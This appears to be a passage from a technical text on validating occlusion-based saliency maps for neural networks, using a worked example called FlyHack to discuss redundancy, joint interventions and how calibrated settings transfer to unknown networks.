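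Redundancy is a more serious problem because it leaves the causal set itself incomplete. In *FlyHack*, even the exact single effects were a poor guide to how connections work together. The network passed the test if it still read the direction and strength of motion correctly in at least six of eight clips after all but the top-ranked connections were cut. Passing required a median of 320 of the 604 connections when they were ranked by their true single effects, and all 604 when they were ranked by attribution patching, even though attribution patching had predicted the single effects very well.

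The remedy is to change several pixels together, but the result depends on how many stay visible. Suppose an image has four pixels, all bright, and the output is 1 if at least two are bright. Covering one pixel changes nothing, because three remain. Revealing one pixel on an otherwise black image also changes nothing, because one is not enough. Blücher and colleagues point out that these two types of method correspond to the two ends of the Shapley calculation, where all or none of the other features are visible. Here, only the cases in between show a pixel's effect.

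A tester can reach those cases by covering a random half of the screen and then switching each pixel on and off. Each of the four pixels affects the output when exactly one of the other three is visible, which happens in 3 of 8 cases. With 20 random halves, the chance of missing a given pixel is less than 1 in 10,000. Using the same 20 halves for every pixel takes 20 × 7,057 = 141,140 runs per state, so the test is practical for a few dozen states but not for thousands.

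Covering half the screen also produces a strongly out-of-distribution input, so some pixels may appear causal only because the network's response has become erratic. Joint tests can also mislead when the replacement values contain information about the answer, as happened when *FlyHack* replaced the other connections with their averages over the film under test. It found sets with a median of 4.5 connections that seemed to reproduce the behaviour, but only 3 of the 16 sets contained any path from the model's light receptors to its output.

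No intervention avoids all these faults, so it is better to build several causal sets: one from single pixels, one from random halves, and one from whole objects that the game removes cleanly. Pixels that appear in every set are the most reliable targets, though there may be few of them. In *FlyHack*, an average of only 5 to 7 of the 20 strongest connections were in the top 20 under all three types of replacement. The results should report the map's score against each set separately, because a good score against only the set that most resembles a setting is not enough reason to choose that setting.

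### Applying the settings to an unknown network

Calibrating on a known network gives weak evidence about which settings will work on an unknown one, because networks can behave differently even when they have similar training and play the same game equally well. The 50 networks in *FlyHack* share one architecture and one task. With eight types of motion-detecting cells silenced, 40 of them got at most two of eight clips right, but two still got six right. Clark and colleagues also found that different types of network produced very different explanations, even though all of them solved the problem well.

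Whether the settings carry over depends on a handful of properties, most of which the tester can examine on the new network:

| Property that should match | Error if it doesn't | Check on the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Target output and its scale | The display threshold is too high or too low | Compare the spread of the output over many states |
| Background of the images | The fill hides objects or adds new ones | Compare the colours under the patches with the fill |
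| Response to the occluder | More false marks | Cover empty areas and count how often the chosen action changes |
| Size of the causal regions | Too much blur, or no response | Repeat some maps with a smaller and a larger patch |
| Redundancy | Blank areas that matter | Cover pairs of patches or whole objects |
| Role of absent objects | Blank areas that matter | Insert an object where there is none |

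The last three checks can reveal a difference between the two networks, but no manageable number of them can rule out a role for redundancy or absence.

Exhaustive testing doesn't require a known system, only the ability to run the network many times. For many networks, the tester can therefore calibrate the method on the same agent whose behaviour needs explaining. The full test of an 84 × 84 input takes 21,169 runs per state, while a map with 4 × 4 patches at stride 4 takes 442. The tester can run the full test on a few hundred states, choose the map's settings from the results, and use only the map on all the others. The results then have to carry over only to other states of the same agent, which is a much smaller step than from a known system to a different network. The states for the full test should include rare situations, since a later level may have a different background or more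 objects.

The tester cannot try replacing every pixel when each run is slow or the input is very large. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so trying three replacement values at each would take about 150,000 runs. The tester then has to rely on other networks whose causal pixels are known, and can measure how well settings transfer between them. With five such networks, the tester chooses the settings on four, scores them on the fifth, and repeats this until each network has been left out once. If the chosen settings score 0.40 on the network left out, and the best settings for that network score 0.45, the transfer lowered the score by 0.05. A small drop for all five gives some reason to trust the settings on a sixth network of the same kind. If the drop is large for even one, the tester needs to find out which property made that network different before using the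 settings on a network whose causal pixels are unknown.
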